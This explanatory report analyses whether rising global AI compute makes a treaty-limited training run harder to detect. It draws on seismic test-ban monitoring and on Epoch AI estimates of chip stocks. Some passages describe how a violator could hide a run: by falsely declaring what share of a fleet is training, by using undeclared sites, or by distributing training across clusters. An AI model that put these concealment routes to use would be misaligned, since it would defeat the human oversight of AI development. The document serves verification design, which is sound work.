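# Growing global AI compute and the detection of training runs of a fixed size

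## The seismic comparison and the argument from growth

Compute is the work that AI chips do, or their capacity to do it. Several proposed international agreements would limit how much compute anyone may put into a single AI model, but such a limit does little good unless the other parties can detect violations. People who think about this problem often compare it with listening for underground nuclear explosions. However, the background noise that earthquakes and ocean waves create on a seismometer stays about the same from year to year, while the lawful computing that surrounds a forbidden AI project more than doubles every year. This growth seems to make such a project easier to hide over time, though that conclusion is less obvious than it looks.

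The question is relevant to policy debates in late 2026. In November, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), proposed legislation to slow the most advanced AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The same day, the British government asked for urgent international agreement on keeping AI under human control in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

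### Counting a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. Chips repeatedly process examples, measure the model's errors and adjust the numbers slightly. Further training that substantially improves an existing model also counts as a training run.

The unit of account is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. The size of a run is its total number of FLOP from start to finish. For scale, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros. (FLOP per second is a speed. The two are easy to confuse.)

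Chips differ in speed, so it helps to count them in a common unit. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations per second at its peak; a chip with four times that peak counts as four. Real computations fall short of the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another, and the fraction they achieve is their utilization. The size of a run is then:

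FLOP = H100-equivalents × 1.98 × 10^15 × utilization × seconds

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), gives an example in which 16 H100s take around a week to perform 10^22 FLOP. Putting those figures into the formula gives a utilization of about 52 percent. At the same utilization, a run of 10^25 FLOP would take 16,000 H100s a week, or about 1,100 of them a hundred days. A limit in FLOP fixes only the product of chips and time, so a violator can choose to use many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer.

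The treaty limit is the training run size, in FLOP, at which an agreement starts to ban runs or require its parties to declare them. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) collected proposals for outright bans, with limits ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

The treaty's drafters would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they use compute because it is an available proxy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* (2026) calls this proxy imperfect but useful because the most capable systems tend to come from the largest runs. The main advantage of compute over the alternatives is that chips and their electricity use can be measured while the model is still being trained, whereas a capability test needs a model to test. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) argues that a regime that detects a prohibited run only after someone has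 trained and copied the model provides information but no warning.

Compute is also physical. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, contrasts chips with data, algorithms and finished models, which people can copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that only a few companies have enough chips for the largest runs. But compute is not a permanent stand-in for capability. Better training methods get more capability from the same number of FLOP, and, as Daley notes, letting a finished model compute for longer on each question can add abilities without a new training run.

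### The precedent of the test ban

An underground nuclear explosion sends waves through the rock, and distant seismometers record the motion. Analysts compare the records to work out where the waves started and judge whether an explosion or an earthquake caused them. One instrument is often not enough, according to Eos, so researchers combine readings from several seismometers spread over a small area. The International Monitoring System, which serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, has about 300 stations, some of which sample the air instead of the ground, and *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports no known major failure of the system. The comparison appeals to writers on AI because the instruments work at a distance and between states that do not trust each other. AMC Insights (2026), a publication of the Alva Myrdal Centre in Uppsala, lists seismic arrays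 and satellites among "national technical means", the instruments a state operates on its own authority, and sees benefits in using such means to monitor an AI treaty. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told the Center for Humane Technology that a verifiable ban on underground tests would have been impossible without the technology to detect them. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, from Amodo, a firm that builds monitoring hardware, cites Project Vela, an American research programme on detecting nuclear tests, as an example to follow.

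Daley draws a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year and the United States was asking for seven. The difference mattered because seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

The main problem in that episode was look-alike activity, meaning legitimate events that resemble the forbidden one. Sensor noise is a separate problem. It is unwanted signal at the instrument, such as the tremor from wind and surf, and it can hide a weak signal. Look-alikes matter a good deal in monitoring AI training, because plenty of training is lawful and, as MIRI points out, most chips that run AI models for customers can also train them.

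Monitors of either kind can report a detection threshold, the smallest explosion or training run that they find with a stated probability. They should also report a false alarm rate, the fraction of legitimate activities that they wrongly flag, because a monitor who flagged every data center would miss no training run in a data center. Daley says negotiators will fight over how large an undeclared run the regime must be able to detect, with what probability, and how quickly, which together come close to defining a detection threshold.

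### The argument

The worry about growth comes down to this:

1. The treaty limit is a fixed number of FLOP.
2. Legitimate compute grows by a large factor each year.
3. The smallest run that monitors can find grows in step with legitimate compute.
4. So a run at the limit eventually falls below what monitors can find, and hiding it becomes easier.

The conclusion does not follow without premise 3, which usually goes unstated. A fixed limit and growing compute imply only that the run's share of global compute falls. A run of 10^25 FLOP spread over a hundred days occupies about 1,100 H100-equivalents in any year, which is 0.11 percent of a stock of one million and half that percentage of a stock of two million. The falling share affects detection only if what monitors can find depends on it. Similarly, a bank that doubles its deposits can still notice a missing million if it reconciles each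 account, but might not if it only weighs the vault.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that legitimate compute starts at 100 units and doubles every year, that a run at the treaty limit takes 16 units, and that monitors can at first find any run of 2 units or more.

| Year | Legitimate compute | Run at the limit | Threshold, if it grows in step | Threshold, if it grows as the square root | Threshold, if it stays put |
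|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 16 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 200 | 16 | 4 | 2.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 800 | 16 | 16 | 5.7 | 2 |
| 4 | 1,600 | 16 | 32 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 6,400 | 16 | 128 | 16 | 2 |
| 7 | 12,800 | 16 | 256 | 22.6 | 2 |

If the detection threshold grows in proportion to compute, monitors can no longer detect the run after year three. If it grows only as the square root of compute, as expected when many independent errors partly cancel, they can detect the run until year six. If the threshold stays constant, they can always detect the run, even though its share of compute falls from 16 percent to 0.25 percent by year six.

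Let L be the limit, C legitimate compute today, g its yearly growth factor and e the fraction of C that a run must reach before monitors find it. Under premise 3, monitors can no longer detect a run of size L after ln(L / eC) / ln g years. If the detection threshold grows only as some power a of compute, the time is that figure divided by a. Premise 3 is therefore stronger than the conclusion needs, since any threshold that grows without bound will eventually exceed a fixed limit. But that could take decades, and the agreement would have had other problems by then.

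The closest published claim to premise 3 is in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which ties verifiability to the size of the threshold relative to all AI compute, because a small enough fraction may lie within the margin of error. The premise is plausible where monitors work from totals. They might estimate a site's FLOP from its electricity use, subtract what the owner has declared, and ask about the remainder. A 1 percent error in the estimate amounts to twice as many FLOP at a site twice the size, and Wasil and colleagues already suspect that coarse energy measurements can catch only large violations. The premise looks much weaker where monitors check chips one by one. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that, in that case, a smaller compute requirement does not by itself weaken the monitoring, although enforcement costs more as the number of possible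 violators rises.

Whether monitors keep up also depends on how much effort goes into monitoring. They could easily fall behind an industry that doubles every year if their budget and instruments stay fixed, but there is less reason to expect this if their budget grows with the industry. Their methods may also improve. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still judged that states could verify rules on data-center AI within a few years if they worked at it seriously.

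Premise 1 is also an idealization, and probably one that favors the monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the compute that dangerous capabilities require, so a limit would have to fall over time to keep covering them. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) adds that compute gets cheaper, so more actors can afford a run at any fixed limit. The argument still holds the limit fixed to isolate the effect of growth in legitimate compute.

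### Inside a known fleet, or at an undeclared site

So far "hiding a run" has covered two different acts. The first is hiding a run inside a known fleet (all the AI chips that one company or one country operates). The monitors know that the chips exist and where they are, but not what they are being used for. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which a developer claims that 80 percent of its data center is serving users and 20 percent is training, when the whole facility is working on one large run. The second is running the computation at an undeclared site, a data center that its owner has not reported, so the chips there are missing from the monitors' records.

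Much of the literature makes this distinction in different terms. Wasil and colleagues separate unauthorized training from unauthorized data centers, and Baker and colleagues separate accounting for known data centers from ruling out hidden ones. Some cases fall into both categories. For example, a run spread over several firms or countries may use declared chips in one place and undeclared chips in another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that progress in distributed training may make even small clusters useful for large runs when combined.

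Growth affects the two acts differently. For a run inside a known fleet, the growth of that fleet matters, regardless of how fast compute grows elsewhere. As the fleet expands, the same run takes up a smaller share of it, so the owner can cover the run with a false entry that is smaller relative to the total. Premise 3 applies most naturally to this case, provided the monitors rely on totals.

This dilution does not occur at an undeclared site. The forbidden run may be the only thing the site does, and a lawful data center that opens 500 kilometers away does not reduce the site's heat or electricity use. Growth can still help the violator in other ways. In a larger chip market, the same number of diverted chips leaves a proportionally smaller gap in the sales records. More lawful data centers mean more candidates for analysts to rule out. Faster chips, as distinct from more chips, fit the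 same FLOP into a smaller building, and Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection from outside gets much harder as buildings shrink. There is no particular reason to expect any of these effects to keep pace with the growth of the world's stock. One of them might even stop. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that if states managed to track every new chip from the factory into a monitored facility, hidden sites could draw only on chips that already existed when the agreement began, and later growth would add nothing to that supply.

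## Background noise and detection thresholds in seismic monitoring

Premise 3 of the argument from growth is that the smallest training run monitors can detect grows at the same rate as legitimate compute. This treats legitimate computing like background noise at a measuring instrument. Seismologists have measured for decades how noise limits detection. Their results show what the premise would imply if it were true, and how well the comparison applies to AI.

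### How a threshold arises

Analysts can see the wave from a small explosion only if it stands out from the constant tremor at the seismometer. It must stand out at several stations, because they need several arrival times to locate the event. *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a National Research Council technical assessment for the US government, therefore defines the detection threshold at a given place as the smallest event that three or more stations would detect with 90 percent probability.

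The detection threshold varies with the distance to the nearest stations and with the rock in between. It also changes over time. For example, a storm that shakes the coast raises the noise at nearby stations. Kvaerna and Ringdal (1998) described a way to calculate the threshold continuously from station data. This gives an upper limit on the size of any event that might have occurred, so even when analysts find nothing, they can state how large an explosion they could have missed.

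Seismologists measure size by magnitude, a logarithmic scale on which each unit represents a tenfold increase in the amplitude of ground motion. The most relevant version here is body-wave magnitude, written mb, which is measured from waves that travel through the Earth's interior. If the noise doubles, a wave must be twice as large to stand out equally well, so the detection threshold rises by log10(2), or about 0.3 units.

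### From magnitude to yield

A treaty is about explosions, so monitors need to convert magnitude into yield, the energy released. The National Research Council gives this relation for hard rock in regions that carry the waves well, such as eastern Kazakhstan and China's test site at Lop Nor:

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 × log10(Y)

An explosion with a yield of one kiloton, equivalent to a thousand tons of TNT, produces a seismic magnitude of 4.45, and one of 150 kilotons produces about 6.1. Nevada's geology weakens the waves more, so a one-kiloton explosion there produces a magnitude of 4.05.

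The factor of 0.75 partly reflects how states used to test. They buried larger devices deeper to contain them, which reduced the seismic signal. For explosions at a single depth, the factor is 1.0. The National Research Council also uses 1.0 below magnitude 4, because a state testing a very small device would probably not follow the old depth rule. This choice makes the network look slightly less sensitive, since magnitude 3.8 converts to about 220 tons with a factor of 1.0 and about 140 tons with 0.75.

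The International Monitoring System had 38 of its 50 planned primary seismic stations sending data in late 2007. The National Research Council put the network's detection threshold at magnitude 3.8 for the whole world and 3.4 for Asia, Europe and North Africa. Magnitude 3.8 corresponds to a yield of 220 tons where the rock carries seismic waves well and 560 tons where it carries them poorly. Magnitude 3.4 corresponds to 90 and 220 tons. These yields assume that the device is in close contact with the rock. An explosion in a large underground cavity sends out a weaker signal, so the same magnitude would correspond to a larger yield.

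The CTBTO (2026), which runs the system, gives a more cautious figure of about 500 tonnes, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The two figures may be compatible, since a single number for the whole world also has to cover regions that conduct seismic waves poorly. The news outlet Rudaw reports that the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said his staff are "way less confident" below 500 tonnes.

On 22 June 2020, the system recorded two very small seismic events in western China, 12 seconds apart. In February 2026, the United States alleged that China had conducted a nuclear test that day, which China denied, according to Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026). A second statement from the CTBTO (2026) put both events far below 500 tonnes. They were below the threshold, so the system could record them but not reliably identify them. The National Research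 Council had warned that proving a nuclear explosion conclusively at such yields would probably require further evidence, such as radioactive debris or an on-site inspection.

### Why the thresholds fell

Seismic monitoring has become much more sensitive. Before the 1990s, monitors relied mostly on waves recorded thousands of kilometers away, which let them watch a large country from outside its borders. Regional stations, those within about 1,600 kilometers of an event, pick up much smaller events, but the crust distorts the waves they record, and seismologists needed years of research to interpret them. The National Research Council credits the improvement to these regional methods, to many more high-quality digital stations, and to cheaper computing and storage.

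According to the same assessment, distant stations can detect explosions as small as about 200 tons, and regional stations can detect explosions as small as about 20 tons. Instruments at the test site, which would require a separate agreement with the state concerned, could detect explosions as small as about 5 tons.

The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) counts 340 underground tests at the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk between 1961 and 1989. Western seismologists documented most of them at the time from distant stations. After the Soviet Union broke up, researchers gained access to regional recordings from Central Asia and found 26 more, most of them below one kiloton. The recordings had existed all along, but by the time researchers used them to find these tests, it was decades too late to act on the evidence.

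Part of the progress came from dealing better with noise. A seismic array has between 5 and 30 sensors spread over several square kilometers. A wave from a distant explosion crosses them in a predictable order, while much of the noise differs from one sensor to the next. Analysts can shift the recordings so that the wave lines up and then add them together, which strengthens the wave relative to the noise. In a 2026 study described in Eos, Köhler and colleagues trained an AI model on 30 years of array data. The model detected signals most accurately when the researchers combined the sensors' recordings in the traditional way before training. It performed worse in regions outside its training data.

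### How constant the noise is

Ocean waves press on the seafloor and produce a continuous hum in the Earth, and storms have been getting stronger in many places. The newest measurement of the hum, *Global primary and secondary microseism multi-decade geographic variation, secular intensification* (Aster, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used 73 stations with at least 20 years of continuous records, some starting in the late 1980s. The hum's amplitude rose by an average of 0.17 percent a year for oscillations that take 14 to 20 seconds each, and by 0.11 percent a year for those that take 4 to 10 seconds.

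Seismic background noise is increasing, but very slowly. At 0.17 percent a year, it grows by about 5 percent in thirty years, or 0.02 magnitude units. By comparison, the move from distant to regional stations lowered the detection threshold by a full unit.

The increase is also mostly outside the range of wave periods that monitors use to detect explosions. The body waves that reach distant stations typically have periods of 0.3 to 5 seconds, a range that barely overlaps with that of the hum. Surface waves, which travel along the ground with periods of about 20 seconds, are closer to the band where Aster and colleagues found the fastest growth. Analysts use surface waves to tell explosions from earthquakes, so more ocean noise would probably make explosions harder to identify before it made them harder to detect.

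Underwater, by contrast, noise seems to be falling. *Ocean soundscapes and trends from 2003 to 2021* (Ainslie, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) examined recordings from nine of the test-ban network's underwater microphones. Fifteen of its 20 statistical tests showed a significant fall.

Wind turbines in southern Scotland are a better parallel to growing AI compute. They shake the ground slightly, and the Eskdalemuir seismic array, which Britain has used to monitor for nuclear explosions since 1962, can detect the vibration. The Ministry of Defence therefore capped the combined ground motion from all turbines within 50 kilometers of the array at 0.336 nanometers. In January 2018, the ministry's model predicted that a proposed wind farm would exceed the cap, and the ministry has objected to every new turbine in the zone since then, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's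 *Consultation on an Updated Approach to Managing Onshore Wind Turbine Interference* (2026).

Wind power is a lawful industry whose growth threatens to raise the noise at a seismic array used for treaty monitoring. However, the total number of turbines in the country is almost irrelevant, because one turbine 10 kilometers from the array interferes as much as 5,500 turbines 50 kilometers away. To keep the detection threshold from steadily worsening as wind power grows, the government proposes to keep the cap on vibration at the array, ban turbines within 15 kilometers and limit the vibration from each turbine farther out. It is also considering whether to move the sensors into deep boreholes. Surveys at working wind farms helped too, by showing that the old model could overstate the vibration by as much as 36 percent.

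### When an earthquake hides an explosion

Earthquakes create more sudden noise. If waves from an earthquake and an explosion reach a station together, the earthquake may mask the explosion. The National Research Council concluded in 2012 that hiding an explosion this way could not work effectively. Carmichael, Delbridge and Alfaro-Diaz (2025) tested that conclusion in *Signals of Explosions in Earthquakes*.

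Few recordings contain both an explosion and an earthquake, and simulations of small explosions involve too many unknowns, so researchers took recordings of real explosions in Nevada, scaled them down to imitate smaller ones, and added them to background ground motion recorded by the NVAR array. They ran a correlation detector, a program that compares a known waveform with each stretch of the record and reports close matches. It found a shallow 1.7-ton explosion 97 percent of the time in ordinary background noise, but 37 percent of the time when the signal overlapped with an earthquake.

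The earthquakes occurred within 100 seconds of the explosion and about 250 kilometers away, according to the Seismological Society of America's *Could Seismic Signals from Earthquakes Mask the Signals of an Underground Explosion?* (2025). Earthquakes can also hide each other. The detection rate for small repeating events in a swarm fell from 92 to 16 percent, which suggests that earthquake catalogs miss many of them.

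The result seriously corrects the 2012 conclusion, but it concerns very small explosions. A yield of 1.7 tons is about 1/300 of the CTBTO's figure of 500 tonnes. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Can earthquakes hide underground explosions?* (2025), an earthquake can hide an explosion only if the explosion is so small that only a single array could detect it and no radioactive gas or dust escapes. However, the 97 percent rate is a favorable case, because the detector already had the waveform of an explosion at the same place, which it would not have at a new test site.

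### Noise and look-alikes

An earthquake can be noise that masks an explosion's signal, as in the Los Alamos experiment, or it can resemble an explosion itself. Analysts usually deal with noise by using better instruments, placing them closer, or adding more. Resemblance remains a problem even with a perfect recording, so analysts need a feature that distinguishes banned explosions from lawful events.

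Several features help seismologists distinguish earthquakes from explosions. Earthquakes produce stronger surface waves than explosions of the same body-wave magnitude, and more of the sideways shaking called S-waves. An event more than about 10 kilometers deep is also unlikely to be an explosion. Mine blasts are harder to rule out because they are explosions too, and mines use several million tons of explosives a year.

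Look-alikes multiply as the threshold falls. About 21 seismic events a day worldwide exceed magnitude 4.0, and the number grows roughly tenfold for each unit down. Applying that rule to the National Research Council's thresholds gives the following:

| Where the stations are | Threshold (mb) | Approximate yield | Events per day above the threshold, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far away | 3.8 | 200 tons | 33 |
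| Within 1,600 km | 2.8 | 20 tons | 330 |
| At the test site | 2.2 | 5 tons | 1,300 |

The last column overstates the work in the lower two rows, because nobody monitors the whole world that closely, but it shows how much more work a lower threshold would create. In the late 1990s, a prototype of the treaty's data center reported about 50 events a day. Once or twice a year, or once in every 9,000 to 18,000 events, one needed special effort to explain. The National Academy of Sciences mentions two mine collapses and the explosions that accompanied the loss of a Russian submarine. If the same rate held at lower thresholds, analysts would face four to eight such cases a year down to magnitude 3.0 and 40 to 80 down to magnitude 2.0. Each case might lead to a demand for an inspection.

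A region with many earthquakes need not stay hard to monitor, however. Frequent earthquakes once made monitoring the Middle East difficult. Researchers used those earthquakes to learn what lawful events look like there and how the region's rock distorts seismic waves, and the usual methods now work there too.

Growth in AI compute makes a training run of a fixed size harder to detect mostly by adding lawful computing that could be mistaken for it. A new lawful data center gives monitors more to check but does not make their instruments less accurate at other sites. The main exception is monitoring based on a site's total electricity use, where errors in estimating how much lawful work uses can hide the run, much as ground noise hides a weak seismic wave. Whether false alarms grow in proportion to compute depends on how monitors check computing jobs.

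The number of earthquakes above a given magnitude stays about the same from year to year, so seismologists face more earthquakes that resemble explosions only when they choose to search for smaller explosions. But AI compute is more than doubling every year, so monitors searching for training runs of a fixed size may face more look-alikes each year.

### If ground noise grew like compute

Suppose that the noise amplitude under every seismometer grew 2.6-fold a year, a figure chosen to resemble the growth of AI compute, and that nobody improved the network. The threshold would rise by log10(2.6), or about 0.41 magnitude units, each year. Dividing by 0.75 and converting back from logarithms gives a 3.6-fold rise in yield. A network that could at first find one kiloton would deteriorate as follows:

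| Year | Threshold (mb) | Smallest detectable explosion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.45 | 1 kiloton |
| 1 | 4.86 | 3.6 kilotons |
| 2 | 5.28 | 13 kilotons |
| 3 | 5.69 | 46 kilotons |
| 4 | 6.11 | 163 kilotons |

After about four years, the network would miss an explosion of 150 kilotons, the limit that the United States and the Soviet Union set in their Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. In reality, monitors could easily check compliance with that limit from distant stations. If noise instead grew at the 0.17 percent a year that Aster and colleagues measured in the faster-growing band, the network would take about 2,200 years to lose that much sensitivity.

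Adding sensors would offset the rising noise only briefly. When noise is independent across sensors, averaging their readings reduces it only by a factor of the square root of the number of sensors. If noise rose 2.6-fold each year, the network would need 6.8 times as many sensors each year to offset it, so an array of 30 would need more than 60,000 after four years.

If lawful computing acted as pure sensor noise, premise 3 would look like this, and the result would be disastrous for any treaty. But the illustration overstates the danger in several ways. One is that it assumes 2.6 times as much activity produces 2.6 times as much amplitude. Vibrations from independent sources partly cancel, so their combined amplitude grows as the square root of their number, and 2.6 times as many sources would produce only about 1.6 times the noise. The proposed British limit on turbines seems to follow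 the same rule, since it allows each one a certain number of nanometers per square root of a megawatt. If noise grows this way, it would take almost eight years before the network could no longer detect a 150-kiloton test.

In the illustration, noise also rises at every station at once. New data centers are more like turbines at various distances from the array, most of them too far from any particular sensor to affect it.

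A nuclear explosion releases its energy in a fraction of a second, so each station can record it only once. A large training run can last for months, so monitors can measure the same site repeatedly and average out random errors. Averaging doesn't remove an error that is the same every day, such as the error from a false declaration of what half the chips are doing.

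## How fast the stock of AI compute grows and who holds it

Premise 2 of the argument from growth is that legitimate compute grows by a large factor each year. The main public evidence is *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI that estimates how many AI chips the largest makers have sold. By the end of 2025 they had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, three times the total a year earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of those were probably running.

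The global stock of AI compute has grown in recent years, with published estimates ranging from 2.5-fold to 3.3-fold a year, but nobody knows how long such growth can last. Monitors would also need to know who has the chips and what the owners do with them.

### Estimating the stock from sales

Nvidia sells more AI chips than any other company. It reports its revenue every quarter but rarely says how many chips it has shipped. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how researchers estimate that number from revenue. They split Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware among chip models, using what the company tells investors, and divide each part by an estimated price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this revenue was about $102 billion, enough to buy 3.6 million H100s at $28,000 each.

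They then convert the chips to H100-equivalents by peak speed. In Epoch AI's data, a B200 from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation counts as about 2.5 H100s. An H20, which Nvidia slowed down to comply with American export rules, counts as only 0.15.

Nvidia's occasional disclosures provide a check on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. If each Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 of the older chips, the model's total is about 7 percent too low, which is good for an estimate that relies on press reports for prices.

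Compute from the other chipmakers is harder to estimate. Google designs its own chips, TPUs, but buys them through Broadcom, so researchers have to estimate both what Google pays Broadcom and what a single TPU costs. For Amazon they rely mainly on one disclosure and the size of its known data centers, and for Huawei on outside analysts. Each chip model and period has a separate estimate, and most of the 90 percent intervals span a factor of about two. Some of the errors should cancel in the total, but errors from using the same wrong price every quarter would not. Such errors would do little harm to premise 2, because an estimate that is always 20 percent too low still grows at the right rate.

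Estimates of the world total can also contain counting errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that its companion database of chip owners counted some of Oracle's chips twice. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026), the mistake had inflated the total by 5 percent, or about a million H100-equivalents, which is almost as much compute as Anthropic was using for all its work.

Buyers also need time to install chips. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of the year it had cut this to weeks. The delay between sale and use can be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the chips reach the company that will run them. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if chips start work one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two. The estimates differ this much because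 sales grow so fast that a single quarter accounted for about a fifth of all the compute ever sold. A monitor who compared sales with running chips would therefore find a gap of millions of H100-equivalents even if nobody had hidden any chips.

The estimates don't account for chips that owners have retired. This has had little effect so far because about two-thirds of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was less than a year old.

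### Growth rates that measure different things

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that total computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 percent interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This figure is actually the growth rate of quarterly sales, because researchers fitted the trend to the compute sold in each quarter. In October, Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The first rate is higher mainly because it covers a longer period that includes 2023, when sales grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

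In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimated that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. The 4.6× in the title is the growth in capacity to run AI agents, which also depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips. A treaty limit in FLOP covers only arithmetic, so 2.6 is the relevant figure here.

If sales grow by a constant factor each year, the total stock eventually grows by that factor too. But after a surge like that of 2023, the stock grows faster than sales for a few years, because so little had accumulated before. In 2025, sales grew 2.7-fold and the stock threefold. These figures are enough to estimate how much compute the makers sold in each year, and the table below continues the series on the assumption that sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year.

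| Year | Sold during the year (million H100-equivalents) | Growth in sales | Sold in total by the end of the year (million) | Growth in the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | | 6.7 | |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 2.7-fold | 20 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026, extrapolated | 33 | 2.5-fold | 53 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027, extrapolated | 83 | 2.5-fold | 137 | 2.6-fold |

Growth of 2.6-fold in a year thus fits both sales and the stock, and the three published rates do not conflict.

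On the same assumption, makers had sold about 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of September 2026. With a lag of one quarter, that many would be running at the end of the year. In May, Epoch AI thought computing capacity could plausibly grow two- to threefold a year, which would put total sales between 40 and 60 million by the end of 2026. Shipments of Google's TPUs provide a partial check. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, up from about 0.8 million in the same quarter of 2025, so these shipments also grew 2.5-fold.

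Much of the recent growth came from faster chips. Epoch AI's estimates for all the makers it tracks add up to about 2.25 million chips in the third quarter of 2024 and 2.7 million a year later. The number of chips rose by 20 percent, while their combined capacity became 2.9 times as large. The gap between these growth rates was unusually wide because buyers were switching to Blackwell that year. More recently, the number of chips has mattered more. Broadcom, for example, shipped about 65 percent more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second.

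The difference matters for premise 3, which ties the detection threshold to legitimate compute. In the third quarter of 2025, monitors who inspected each new chip would have had only a fifth more work than a year earlier, while monitors who estimated total FLOP would have had almost three times as much new compute to account for.

### Whether the growth will last

Money is the most obvious limit on growth. Capital spending by the hyperscalers has been growing about 70 percent a year, while AI chips have become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that compute grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3), slightly below the recent rate. Epoch AI expected global spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 percent of world output. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the five hyperscalers would soon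 invest more than their operations bring in, so further growth would depend more on savings, loans and outside investors. In August, however, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Chip production is another limit. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called it a binding constraint on the growth of AI compute in 2026, because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

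Electricity may be the hardest limit. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At that rate, the 20 million sold by then would need 22 gigawatts, and the 33 million that the table shows for 2026 would need another 37 gigawatts. Newer chips use less power per operation, so the true need is lower. But the extrapolation implies that companies will connect more power for AI in 2026 than in all previous years combined, which is some reason to doubt it. The largest sites show no shortage so far. The record for power capacity at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

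Epoch AI sees some signs in the sales data that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had not yet contributed to recorded sales by the end of July 2026.

There is little sign of weak demand. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, estimated that demand for AI model output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. The price of renting AI chips had risen about 30 percent by May. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* put annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A slowdown in the next year or two would therefore probably come from limited supply.

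The stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. If spending stayed at its 2026 level and chips kept becoming 30 percent more cost-effective each year, makers would sell about 43 million H100-equivalents in 2027 and 56 million in 2028. The stock would grow 1.8-fold in 2027 and 1.6-fold in 2028.

### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. Almost 4 million of those were in TPUs.

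The share of compute held outside these five companies fell from 37 to 29 percent over that period. But the total stock grew so much that the amount held outside them rose from about 1 million to almost 6 million H100-equivalents.

Owners are often not the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, while the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta use only part of what their parent companies own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each of the five leading developers was using in December 2025:

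| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million that were probably running. If installation takes two quarters and only 12 million were running, their share is about half.

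Even these developers do not spend most of their compute on training runs for new models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research, which includes training. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A monitor at a leading developer would therefore see a few very large runs among many small ones, alongside much computing for customers.

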